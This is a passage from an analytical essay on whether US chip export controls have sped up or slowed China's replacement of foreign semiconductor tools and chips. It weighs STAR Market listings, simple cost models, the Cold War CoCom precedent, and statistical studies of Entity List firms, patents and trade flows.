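Money raised by listing can speed up substitution. ACM Shanghai, which makes wafer-cleaning machines, joined the STAR Market in 2021. Its general manager, Wang Jian, told Huang in 2025 that the company had begun preparing three further types of machine before it listed but had too little money for research. Wang said all three would probably have gone on sale later without the listing. He was speaking for a newspaper feature celebrating the STAR Market's anniversary, so he was probably somewhat generous about its role, but his explanation makes sense for a business with high research costs.

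Shanghai Super Silicon (上海超硅), a maker of silicon wafers, shows how early in its development a company can apply to go public. In June 2025 it sought to raise 4.97 billion yuan, partly to expand production of the 12-inch wafers that modern chip factories use. Its losses had grown from 2022 to 2024, and it had about 1.6% of the world market. The leading wafer makers are Japanese, so American firms do not hold the chokepoint it is working on, but China's listing rules still favour it.

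Companies that listed on the STAR Market without profits have a mixed record. According to Huang, 54 had done so by July 2025, and 22 of them had since become profitable. An analysis by the economist Liang Ding, cited by The Wire China, found that most of the 54 had done worse than the market's leading companies.

### Did the controls change the rules?

A defender of TechRadar's account could accept all of this and still argue that US controls caused the preference for chokepoint companies. On this view, the controls frightened the Chinese government into opening the stock market to companies such as Moore Threads and made investors eager to buy their shares. The selection effect would then be one way the controls helped.

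Chinese officials began to speak of "strangleholds" after the United States cut off ZTE in 2018. China Economic Review's *China chipmaker Moore Threads gets fast track IPO approval* links the company's quick approval to US restrictions and to Beijing's wish for a self-sufficient chip industry. About 4.8 million retail investors applied for Moore Threads shares, perhaps because of doubts about Nvidia's future sales in China, and only 0.036% of applications succeeded.

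The timing is weaker evidence that the controls prompted chip companies to go public. Pan and Cao report in *Tech war* that exchanges approved nine chip-related IPOs in one month in late 2022, soon after the October rules, with planned proceeds of 21.6 billion yuan. But the exchanges had approved seven in the same month of 2021, and an economist at the bank Natixis told Pan and Cao that deal sizes had been steady for several quarters. Companies also prepare for an IPO well in advance, so rules only weeks old can have prompted few of these applications.

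The reply also accounts for only part of the selection effect. Regulators cut listings in August 2023 because share prices were falling, and nothing in the announcement concerned American technology. US controls may help explain why regulators spared some chip companies, but they are a poor explanation for the cut itself. Without the cut, the same number of chokepoint listings would have been a much smaller share of the total.

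### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Applications by industry and year would be a better measure than listings, because companies apply before the exchange chooses among them. If the controls had drawn more companies into chokepoint work, the number of applicants should have risen, not only their success rate. Rejections and withdrawals by industry would show how strongly regulators favored certain industries. Applications are still an imperfect measure, since companies that expect to fail may never apply and those that expect priority may apply early.

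Venture funding often comes years before a listing. A shift of private money towards restricted technologies after October 2022 would support the claim that the controls changed investors' behaviour. Overall fundraising by mainland venture capital and private equity funds fell by more than 40% in 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, who add that US limits on investment in Chinese AI and chips tightened funding further. State-linked funds also complicate this test because they follow the same priorities as the regulators.

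The most useful comparison would be between chokepoints that US controls affect and those they don't, because China's listing rules favour both. Superconducting magnets for MRI scanners and advanced AI processors can each qualify as foreign-dominated products, but US chip controls restrict only the processors. If listing applications and private funding grew equally fast for both kinds of product, the Chinese government's own preferences would be the likelier cause. Faster growth in the restricted products would be evidence that the controls had an effect.

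## Why a ban could speed up substitution, and why it might not

The incentive that TechRadar attributes to American sales bans can remove a chokepoint only if Chinese buyers move their orders to local suppliers, because of a ban or because they fear one. Those orders must then pay for research and give the suppliers practice, and that practice must close the quality gap with foreign products.

The argument fits chipmaking tools best, because a lack of customers had held Chinese toolmakers back. The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge*, published in mid-2023, describes a vicious cycle. Chinese toolmakers were too small to do much research. In 2021 Applied Materials alone spent more on research than the five largest listed Chinese toolmakers earned in revenue. Their machines lagged, so Chinese chip factories bought foreign ones to avoid spoiling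 wafers. With few machines running in factories, the toolmakers gained little of the experience they needed to improve them. State money did not break the cycle, since only 2.7% of the national chip fund went directly to toolmakers.

A ban can speed up substitution by leaving factories without a foreign alternative. A former employee of the toolmaker Naura told Reuters that chip factories such as SMIC preferred American equipment and hardly gave Chinese firms a chance until the 2023 restrictions (*China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers*, Daily Sabah, 2025). But Reuters also reported that Chinese authorities have been telling chipmakers that at least half the equipment in new production lines must be Chinese, with exceptions for advanced lines. One of its sources said this rule had sped up Naura's work on etching. Because the rule leads factories to buy Chinese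 machines even where they could still buy foreign ones, an order for a Naura machine could result from the US restrictions, the Chinese rule or both.

Chinese chipmakers have turned to Japanese, Dutch, Taiwanese, Israeli and South Korean competitors of American firms, as well as to Chinese suppliers, according to a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024). A factory that replaces an American machine with a Japanese one is less exposed to US export controls, but it still depends on a foreign supplier.

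### The buyer's choice

Suppose a foreign tool costs 100 and a local one costs 130, including the wafers it spoils. If the foreign supplier were cut off, the buyer would lose 400 in halted production. If the chance of a cut-off is *p*, the foreign tool's expected cost is 100 + 400*p*. That equals 130 when *p* is 30/400, or 7.5%, so a buyer who thinks the risk is higher expects to save money by choosing the local tool.

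In general, the buyer switches when the risk exceeds the local tool's extra cost divided by the loss it avoids. Other invented figures can give quite different answers.

| Situation | Extra cost of local tool | Loss it avoids | Risk at which buyer switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 30 | 400 | 7.5% |
| Local tool performs much worse | 100 | 400 | 25% |
| Local tool needs foreign parts that a cut-off would also stop | 30 | 200 | 15% |
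| Buyer has stockpiled foreign tools and parts | 30 | 150 | 20% |

Because the threshold can be so low, fear of a ban can lead buyers to switch suppliers even if no ban is imposed. The memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it. Nikkei Asia reported that more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time, as cited in Gregory Allen's 2024 CSIS study of the equipment industry, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

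Once a buyer has crossed the threshold, increasing the threat does not lead it to place more orders. Relaxing the controls does not bring the buyer back either, unless it believes that the risk has fallen below 7.5% again. Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that companies cannot build billion-dollar businesses around technology that the next rule change might take away. After Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025, few Chinese buyers could have put the risk below 7.5%.

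Stockpiling weakens the argument that a ban speeds up substitution, at least for a while, because it sends money to foreign suppliers. The three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). According to the 2024 CSIS study, the most likely reason is that Chinese factories were buying ahead of the next round of controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. The China Project had reported a year earlier that hoarding was giving way to demand for Chinese machines. Both could be true, since China was building enough older-chip factories to raise sales of both foreign and local tools.

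### How practice lowers costs

In many industries, a producer's costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time its cumulative output doubles. Suppose the local toolmaker has sold 100 machines and its cost per machine, now 130, falls by 10% with each doubling. After *k* doublings the cost is 130 × 0.9^*k*, which reaches 100 after about two and a half doublings, or roughly 560 machines in total. How long that takes depends on annual sales and on how much the firm learns from each machine.

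| | Machines sold a year | Fall in cost per doubling | Years to match the foreign price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 20 | 10% | 23 |
| Ban moves orders to the local firm | 100 | 10% | 5 |
| Ban moves orders but halves the rate of learning | 100 | 5% | 34 |

In the last row, the local firm sells five times as many machines but catches up more than ten years later than it would have without a ban. Extra orders are therefore weak evidence that the controls helped, unless the firms that win them keep learning at a similar rate.

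The example holds the foreign price at 100, but foreign toolmakers keep improving too. It also assumes that the local firm has a machine worth buying. A factory can use a Chinese cleaning machine that is somewhat worse than its Japanese rival, but it cannot buy a Chinese EUV machine because nobody sells one. In 2023, The China Project judged that SMEE, then China's only lithography company, was at least ten years behind, and found no confirmation that factories used its machines in mass production. The China Project expected the controls to help Chinese toolmakers with older generations of chips but not with the most advanced ones.

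### What a ban takes away

Foreign toolmakers taught their Chinese customers as well as supplying them. Before October 2022, they could help plan an advanced chip factory, install and repair its machines, and solve production problems. Industry sources told CSIS that these foreign firms sometimes also did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. Until then, Chinese toolmakers could also generally buy critical American components and expert advice. Replacing those inputs is a large task. ASML developed its EUV machines with a few thousand suppliers, including Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for power sources, and China has no comparable network.

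*Rethinking Export Controls*, by Dallas, argues that partnerships between companies now matter more for long-term innovation than access to advanced products. Chip factories and design-software firms, for instance, work closely together even when neither sells to the other. If he is right, a ban could do lasting harm by ending this cooperation, even if Chinese firms still obtained the banned product. But he also expects some Chinese firms to redesign their products to avoid needing the restricted technology. After Huawei lost access to 7-nanometre chips, it built its 5G base stations with 28-nanometre ones. A redesign like this makes the chokepoint irrelevant even though no Chinese supplier has matched the foreign product.

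Losing a foreign supplier's help can also create business for a local one. When Lam Research could no longer service some of its machines in China after the 2023 restrictions, Naura developed replacements for their worn chucks, which hold the wafer during processing, according to Daily Sabah.

Research spending gives a rough indication of the net effect. At the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers, it grew very quickly from 2015, before the main controls, and kept growing after 2021, but more slowly. The 2024 CSIS study offers a plausible explanation for the slowdown. The controls of 2018 to 2020 made China keener to support local toolmakers but left foreign help available. By 2022 China was already almost as keen as it could be, so the new rules added little motivation and removed much of the help. The study acknowledges that stockpiled foreign tools could also explain the slowdown, and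 so could the firms' size, since large firms find it harder to keep doubling their budgets. The figures also leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which do not publish accounts.

### Banning chips and banning the tools to make them

A ban on selling a product to China tends to win orders for Chinese companies that make alternatives and harm Chinese companies that use it. When Washington restricts Nvidia's processors, Chinese chip designers gain customers, but Chinese AI developers lose good hardware. When it restricts chipmaking machines, the Chinese toolmaker Naura gains customers, but the chipmaker SMIC loses equipment it needs. Restrictions on foreign chips also bring SMIC orders, which the restrictions on machines make harder to fill.

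Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, based a policy proposal on this difference. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands would stop selling China the tools for chips at 45 nanometres and below, but keep selling it finished chips for peaceful commercial use. Chinese buyers would then have little reason to support local chip factories, and the factories would be unable to catch up. Khan and Flynn estimated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% if advanced capacity counted for more. The estimate assumes that China would lose all its capacity at 45 nanometres and below as its imported machines wore out. That assumption seemed reasonable when Chinese firms made only about 2% of the world's chipmaking equipment, but it ignores the boost that a tool ban gives to local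 toolmakers.

The October 2022 rules restricted chips and chipmaking tools together but let many older machines through. According to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), those machines have allowed Chinese chipmakers to expand much faster than American officials expected. By the logic of Khan and Flynn's plan, this combination was bad because it gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market and left them some of the means to supply it.

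The distinction also explains why some critics of the controls support part of them. ITIF (2025), the technology policy think tank where Castro works, argues that broad chip bans are speeding up China's rise, but wants to keep the allied limits on advanced tools, especially EUV machines. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* credits the tool controls with holding China's output of AI chips in 2026 to 1–2% of American companies' output. If Chinese factories cannot expand, extra demand for Chinese chips mostly lengthens waiting lists.

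Khan and Flynn's advice to keep selling chips also depends on Chinese firms being free to buy them. After the Trump administration approved exports of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government urged firms to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning a cap on imports, according to CSIS's 2026 article *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Renewed sales may therefore do less to discourage substitution than they would have in 2020.

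### Delay now, independence sooner

Whether the controls "helped" China, compared with having no controls, can depend on which kind of production capacity is measured. A ban immediately reduces what China can produce with all the technology it can get, but over time it may increase what China could produce if foreign suppliers stopped selling.

Suppose China's chip industry has a capability of 100 with foreign tools and 20 without them. If its capability without them rises by 4 points a year, China reaches 100 on its own after 20 years, and imports keep it at 100 in the meantime. Now suppose that controls cut off the imports, and the extra orders for local suppliers raise progress to 6 points a year. After five years China is at 50, half of what it would have had with imports, but it becomes independent after a little over 13 years, nearly seven years sooner. If the loss of parts and expertise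 instead slowed progress to 3 points a year, independence would take almost 27 years, so the controls would have both reduced China's capability and delayed its independence.

The two sides of the debate often measure different things. Castro accepts that the controls have hurt China but argues that they will leave it with a stronger industry, writing that delays are not the same as strategic success. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* similarly calls the controls "at best a short-term palliative". TechRadar's claim about chokepoints also concerns China's independence, so evidence that Chinese AI firms are short of chips does not refute it, and the growth of Chinese toolmakers does not establish it because they were already growing before the controls.

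Simple before-and-after comparisons are particularly risky here. The 2026 CSIS article presents a 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022 as following the controls, but the October rules were in force for less than three months of that year. The same caution applies to Chinese successes. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) recounts that news of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips broke in July 2022. Rules issued that October cannot have prompted the work.

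### Would it have happened anyway?

The 2024 CSIS study makes the fullest case that China's push for substitution did not depend on US export controls. In September 2015, a technical roadmap that accompanied Made in China 2025 had already set detailed goals for chipmaking tools. Chinese firms were to supply half of the process equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips before 2020, and 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips before 2025. China was to make its own EUV machines before 2030. Funding followed, including $1.3 billion in state support for Naura in 2021.

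Allen notes that the United States put no export controls on the machines that make silicon solar cells, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the machines. Allen also cites Tesla, which built up Chinese suppliers for its Shanghai factory. The factory now gets more than 95% of its parts locally, and those suppliers also serve Tesla's Chinese rivals. According to a Bernstein Research analysis that Allen cites, China's progress in each part of the chip industry depended on how complex the technology and market were, not on how strict US controls were.

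These examples show that China can overtake foreign suppliers without a ban. They are weaker evidence that a ban makes no difference, because solar cells and car parts are easier to make than chip tools, and Chinese buyers had less reason to insist on imports. Allen cautions against firm conclusions about what controls would have done in those industries. The Tesla case directly supports the idea that a ban can slow substitution, since Tesla taught its Chinese suppliers skills that a ban would have kept from them.

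Three other CSIS analysts, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, put the contrary case most strongly in the 2026 CSIS article. They agree that Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency for decades, but argue that it lacked willing customers because Chinese companies preferred better foreign chips despite official pressure. When the controls threatened access to those chips, they argue, the companies' purchases came into line with what Chinese suppliers were developing. The analysts conclude that the controls may be achieving what decades of industrial policy could not. In support, they note that Chinese-made chips met only about 30% of domestic demand in 2025, against an official target of 70%. The shortfall does show that a government plan doesn't guarantee results, but because the target date fell three years after the main controls, it also suggests that the controls had not transformed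 the market by then.

Chinese official newspapers help to date the change in official attitudes. For *Driven to Self-Reliance*, Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025) searched 482,220 of the newspapers' articles on science and technology from 2005 to 2021. Terms such as "information security" became much more common after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American technology companies had assisted US surveillance. "Chokepoint", "self-reliance" and related terms rose sharply after the US government acted against ZTE in April 2018. Tan and colleagues argue that these shocks settled a long disagreement within the Chinese state between the army and the planning commission, which worried about security, and the commerce and foreign ministries, which valued foreign ties.

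Their reading of the earlier period also challenges Allen's. He treats China's 2006 science plan as an early drive for self-sufficiency in chips. Tan and colleagues find that Chinese policy in those years used foreign investment and cooperation to promote domestic innovation, and that fear of dependence became dominant only from 2014. If so, the claim that "it was already policy" fits the goal of self-sufficiency better than it fits China's willingness to give up foreign technology to reach it. However, the study measures what state newspapers printed, so it does not show what factories bought. Its data also stop before October 2022, and the Snowden revelations were unrelated to export controls.

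Allen accepts that the controls made China's government and companies more eager to replace foreign tools. He denies that eagerness alone speeds up substitution, and he doubts that loosening the controls now would make them less eager. He imagines the United States selling China nuclear submarines. China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards, so the sales would not preserve an American lead. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* argues similarly that China already has the motive to close the gap in chipmaking. The submarine comparison works well for the Chinese state, which would want its own submarines at almost any price, but less well for commercial chip factories, which for years chose foreign machines because they wasted fewer wafers.

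The remaining disagreement is about what was holding Chinese suppliers back. The controls probably sped up substitution if suppliers mainly lacked customers, but probably slowed it if they mainly lacked skill and components. The answer likely differs between cleaning machines, which Chinese firms could already build, and lithography machines, which they could not.

### The Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies imposed similar controls on exports to the Soviet Union. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) which technologies to withhold from the Soviet bloc. The lists included computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery.

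Historians tend to conclude that CoCom delayed the Soviet Union without stopping it. Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of Soviet technology imports, judged the embargo "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 comparison of CoCom with the controls on China. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated that the controls contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. He was assessing his own programme, so the figure may be too high.

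The embargo also leaked. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 over about a decade. In Euromaidan Press' *Export controls need Cold War-style overhaul to stop weapons tech flow* (2025), Olena Tregub and Marc DeVore view CoCom more favourably, pointing out that the Soviet Union never fully got round it. This fits the other evidence, because an embargo can slow its target down even if it leaks badly.

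The Soviet bloc had strong reasons to replace Western chips but never built a competitive industry, which suggests that a ban may not lead to successful substitution. Soviet engineers copied Western designs, which were out of date by the time a factory could produce them. Managers had production quotas to meet and risked missing them if they tried something new. According to the DDR Museum in Berlin, East Germany presented its own one-megabit memory chip in 1988, two years after Toshiba began mass-producing them, and each would have cost about 100 times as much as the Western version.

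Unlike Soviet enterprises, Chinese companies compete with one another, sell to a huge civilian market and have a long record of improving on foreign technology. China is also much harder to isolate. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The 2025 CSIS article adds that many Cold War technologies, such as aircraft engines, were large and changed slowly, while smugglers can hide chips easily. That difference is smaller for chipmaking machines, which are heavy and need skilled installation and maintenance.

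*Hard Then, Harder Now* goes further and suggests that the controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation, citing Huawei's 2023 smartphone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip and the AI company DeepSeek's efficient models. These examples show that Chinese firms can make progress under the controls, but not that they progressed faster than they would have with free access to foreign tools and chips. China's skill at absorbing foreign technology makes it better than the Soviet Union at finding substitutes, but also gives it more to lose when foreign companies stop supplying and teaching its firms.

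## Statistical studies of firms and trade, and a company survey

Economists have found that Chinese companies on the Entity List shrank, replaced American suppliers with Chinese and other foreign ones, and, in most studies, filed more patents. China also bought far more chipmaking equipment from Europe, Japan and Singapore. These results support part of TechRadar's account, because they suggest the controls changed what Chinese companies did. But none of the studies tests whether China can now manage without a particular foreign product.

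### Comparing affected firms with unaffected ones

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in affected firms with the change in similar unaffected ones. Suppose two Chinese chip companies each have revenue of 100, and the US government puts one of them on the Entity List.

| | Revenue before | Revenue after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | 100 | 90 | −10 |
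| Unlisted company | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Estimated effect of listing | | | −40 |

The listed company lost 10, but its unlisted rival's growth suggests that it would have gained 30 without the controls (the counterfactual), so the estimated effect is −40.

The estimate is right only if both companies would have grown equally without the listing. Researchers can check whether they grew at similar rates beforehand, but the US government tends to list large companies in strategic industries, which may also receive more help from the Chinese state. If the listed company would otherwise have reached 150, the listing lowered its figure by 60.

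Unlisted companies also react. Suppose that half of the rival's growth came from customers who left the listed company. Without the listing, both companies would have reached 115. The listing therefore lowered the listed company's figure by 25 and raised the rival's by 15, so China's industry lost only 10. Difference-in-differences would still give −40. TechRadar's claim is about the country, where the effect can be small even when the effect on listed companies is large.

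The method can also understate the controls' effect. If unlisted companies start replacing American parts because they fear being listed next, substitution rises in both groups and the difference between them shrinks.

### What happened to listed companies' finances

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that being put on the Entity List cut Chinese companies' revenue by 58% on average. All three researchers work at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. They looked for the list's 1,227 Chinese entries in Orbis, a database of company accounts, and found enough data on 149. Using accounts from 2012 to 2024, they compared these with companies drawn from about 115,000 unlisted Chinese firms in the same industries. Because companies were added to the list in different years, they compared newly listed companies only with those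 still unlisted at the time.

| Measure | Average effect over five years |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licences | −61% |
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Cost of goods sold | −44% |
| Short-term debts | −42% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit, and two measures of ability to pay debts | No significant effect |

The losses grew with time. In the first year after listing, revenue was 35% lower than the comparison implied, and in the fifth it was 82% lower. The shortfall in employment rose from 17% to 64%. But only companies listed before 2020 have five years of accounts after listing, so some of the increase may come from a change in which companies the figures cover.

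Albertson and colleagues also split the companies by industry, but these results cover only the first three years after listing. No group regained its lost revenue in that time. Electronics and computer companies lost revenue fastest, yet their total assets did not fall significantly, perhaps because the state or Chinese banks supported them. Computer companies cut staff roughly in line with revenue, while electronics companies kept more of their workers and faced higher costs.

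The clearest recovery was in intangible assets, which began to rise again in the fourth and fifth years. Cash also recovered slightly. Albertson and colleagues think new patents explain the rise in intangible assets, but the accounts do not show what those assets were. The companies also kept most of their buildings and machines, so they may have been able to expand again if they found new suppliers.

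These averages leave out the best-known companies. The typical listed company in the study had revenue of about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) and 637 employees before it was listed. Huawei's revenue is hundreds of times larger, so the averages must either exclude it or greatly understate its size. The study also included only companies with three years of accounts after listing, which excludes those added in 2023 and 2024, two of the three years in which Washington listed the most Chinese companies.

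The same requirement excludes companies that closed or stopped reporting, so the study probably understates the damage. The exclusion also makes the finding that listed companies could still pay their debts less informative. However, the study could overstate the damage if a listed company moved business to a new affiliate, because it would count the transferred sales as lost.

The results contradict the idea that the controls helped the typical company they targeted. They are less useful for judging progress on chokepoints, because the study covers 57 industries and measures company size rather than technology. A phone maker that cannot buy chips would shrink, but a chip designer that has lost its foreign factory might also shrink while successfully developing a replacement product. The study also does not count what unlisted Chinese companies gained.

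### Who replaced the American suppliers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese companies turned to new Chinese suppliers after the US restricted them. Their study, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, was published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and revised in 2025. They matched Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two related US lists with a commercial database of which companies supply which, then compared the three years before and after each company's first listing.

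Restricted companies ended more relationships with American suppliers than unrestricted companies did, and formed more new ones with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, so the Chinese share rose as the American share fell. This is the most direct statistical evidence that the controls caused substitution. But the database lists relationships without recording what or how much each supplier sells, so a new Chinese supplier of cables would count as much as one whose processors replaced American ones. The database also relies on what companies disclose, and a restricted company has good reason to publicise its Chinese suppliers and not disclose foreign ones.

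Foreign companies outside the United States that already supplied the restricted Chinese companies also had higher revenue afterwards, especially if they were based in US-allied countries. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more to China until the Dutch government restricted its exports.

Investors seem to have expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 conference poster, reports that shares of Chinese companies supplying firms newly placed under US export restrictions rose 3.48% more than market movements would predict. American suppliers' shares fell 2.93% on the same measure. These changes reflect shareholders' forecasts, which can be wrong about whether a Chinese supplier will manage to make the product.

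The New York Fed study gives a similar figure for American suppliers, whose shares fell by 2.5% in the 20 days after a customer's listing. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 in the sample lost a total of $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue later fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to similar firms, although their investment held up. Within three years, they had not found enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the Chinese ones. The revenue and employment estimates leave out 17 suppliers whose shares reacted more to a later listing than to the first, which may somewhat overstate the average loss.

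Export controls can affect American firms beyond the banned sales. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 US Census Bureau paper, studied the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected American firms also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries.

These losses do not by themselves show that America's technological lead is at risk. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the New York Fed study's authors argues that the lead depends on how American firms compare with their competitors. On this view, an American firm losing a sale to Huawei does less harm than a foreign rival making that sale and helping China catch up. The evidence on non-American suppliers suggests that this is a real risk.

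American suppliers also pulled away from Chinese customers that were not on any list. After one of their customers was restricted, they ended 50% to 75% more relationships with other Chinese companies and formed at least 60% fewer new ones in China. They may have feared further listings, or worried that a buyer would pass their products on to a restricted company. This complicates the study of company finances by Albertson and colleagues, because some of the unlisted companies in its comparison group had probably lost American suppliers too. If that hurt their revenue, the study understates the damage to the listed companies.

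### Patents and research spending

Most studies of innovation find that Chinese companies innovated more after losing access to American products. Albertson and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 and 2025 in which companies on the Entity List filed more patents, became more research-intensive or improved on other measures of innovation. A fifth found gains at other companies in the same business group as a listed company.

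Research intensity, which usually means research spending as a share of revenue, can rise because a company is in trouble. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and spends 10 on research. If its revenue falls by 58%, the average in the finance study, and it cuts research spending to 8, its research intensity rises from 10% to 19% even though it is doing less research. Total research spending and patents are better measures.

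*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses both and has an unusually good comparison group. In 2006 the US government drafted a rule restricting exports to China of 77 categories of goods with civilian and military uses. After public comments it dropped 18 of them and issued the rule for the other 59 in June 2007. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported goods from any of the 59 categories with companies that had imported only goods from the 18, and followed them until 2013.

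Affected companies' research spending rose by 49% relative to the comparison group, and their patent applications by 41%. Their patents covered unrelated technologies as well as the restricted ones, which suggests that they were adapting their products and not just copying what they could no longer buy. By contrast, Chinese companies that had supplied the affected importers with the restricted goods increased their patent applications related to those goods by 361%, probably from a low starting point, but did not significantly increase their other patents.

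This is good evidence that an export control can lead Chinese suppliers to work harder on the restricted product, as TechRadar suggests, but weaker evidence that they succeeded. The affected companies' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90%, and their total imports of those goods fell by 55%. Chinese suppliers may have filled part of the gap, but a patent application does not show that a product works or that anyone buys it.

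The comparison group also has a weakness. American officials chose which goods to drop partly based on how useful they were to China's military, so the goods that stayed on the list were probably more important to Beijing. If the Chinese government increased its support for those technologies after 2007, patents would have risen even without the American rule.

The results also may not apply to today's chip controls. The 2007 rule required a licence only if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. Chinese companies could still buy much other American equipment and expertise, which would have made it easier to develop replacements. The October 2022 rules cut off more of that equipment and expertise.

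Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), published in *Economics and Politics*, uses data on Chinese firms from 2015 to 2022 and treats the Entity List as a hindrance to research. CSIS's 2024 study of the equipment industry found that growth in research spending at China's largest listed toolmakers slowed after 2021, but the study had no comparison group.

The large fall in listed companies' intangible assets can also be consistent with the rise in patents, because intangible assets include licences and software that lose value when a company can no longer use the American technology they depend on. A company could file dozens of patents and still be worse off technologically.

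The studies also disagree about which companies respond. After 2007, the increase in innovation came mainly from companies that the state did not own. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* finds that state-owned companies led the gains among listed companies' Chinese suppliers and competitors. This may be because Beijing had by then made replacing foreign technology a national priority and expected state-owned companies to take the lead. If so, the Chinese government's response accounts for some of the gains, and the effect of the controls depends on how much of that response they provoked.

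Patent counts are also easy to inflate. The STAR Market's tests for applicants include patents, so a company planning to go public has a reason to file for them regardless of US export controls. Difference-in-differences solves this problem only if companies the US has listed and those it hasn't are equally likely to want to go public.

China's 2010 restrictions on rare earth exports led industries elsewhere that used rare earths to innovate and export more, according to a study that Albertson and colleagues cite. That makes it more plausible that American controls had a similar effect in China, though rare earths and chipmaking machines pose very different technical problems.

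### Where China's chip trade went

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found that US controls reduced American chip exports to China by 22% to 36%. Their working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Throwing sand in the chips*, uses monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 for seven exporters and 32 product categories. It covers four rounds of rules, from 2020 to 2023, that applied to sales throughout China, and leaves out the Entity List.

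Their method compares sales of restricted products to China both with sales of the same products to other countries and with sales to China of chip-industry products that the rules did not cover. This removes the effects of worldwide changes in demand for a product and of general changes in trade with China. It cannot fully remove the effect of a rise in China's demand specifically for the restricted products, such as one caused by state-funded chip factories.

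| Exporter | Equipment exports to China | Chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No significant change | −22% to −36% |
| European Union | +139% | No significant change |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Japan | +65% | −16% (weak evidence) |
| South Korea | No significant change | No significant change |
| Malaysia | No significant change | No significant change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

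The evidence for the fall in American chip exports is moderately strong. The paper's preferred estimate is a 22% fall, and one that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the controls had no effect. American chip exports to China also began falling in the second half of 2021, before most of the rules, which raises a further doubt. The paper tests for earlier trends in other countries' exports but not in American ones.

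Trade data also record where a product was shipped from, not which company designed or sold it. Nvidia's processors come from factories in Taiwan, so a ban on selling them can reduce Taiwan's recorded exports to China instead of America's. A machine that an American company builds in Singapore also counts as a Singaporean export. The figures therefore do not measure how much business American companies lost.

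Bonnet and colleagues find no significant change in American equipment exports, which is surprising because the Congressional Research Service's figures show a fall of more than a third between 2021 and 2024. This may be partly because they measure the change relative to other products and destinations, so a fall that also affected those would not count as an effect of the controls. Their data also stop in August 2024.

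Equipment sales to China from the six other exporters rose by 66%, or about $11.45 billion a year. A stricter calculation, which allows for changes in Chinese demand for broad groups of similar products, reduces the increase to about 37%. Most of the growth appeared eight months or more after a rule took effect, and it was much larger after the rules of late 2023 than after those of October 2022. By late 2023, Japan and the Netherlands were bringing in their own restrictions, so Chinese factories had reason to buy before those sales stopped too. The increase may therefore be partly temporary.

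After 2007, by contrast, affected companies also imported less of the restricted goods from the rest of the world. The difference may be because Liu and colleagues followed only companies that had imported the goods before the rule, while national trade figures include purchases by new factories. European and Japanese toolmakers could also still legally sell China many machines that competed with American ones.

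#### Why a Japanese or European machine is not Chinese substitution

A Chinese factory that buys a Japanese etching machine instead of an American one still depends on a foreign supplier. The switch shifts some power over the factory from the US government to the Japanese government. The Japanese and Dutch export controls of 2023 show that those governments can also stop sales.

Buying a Dutch or Japanese machine can delay the switch to Chinese equipment, since it takes an order away from a Chinese toolmaker. But a Chinese factory can use that machine to make chips that replace imported ones. The European and Japanese export figures are therefore evidence against a rapid move to Chinese equipment, though they don't show whether China is making more of its own chips.

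#### China's share of world chip production

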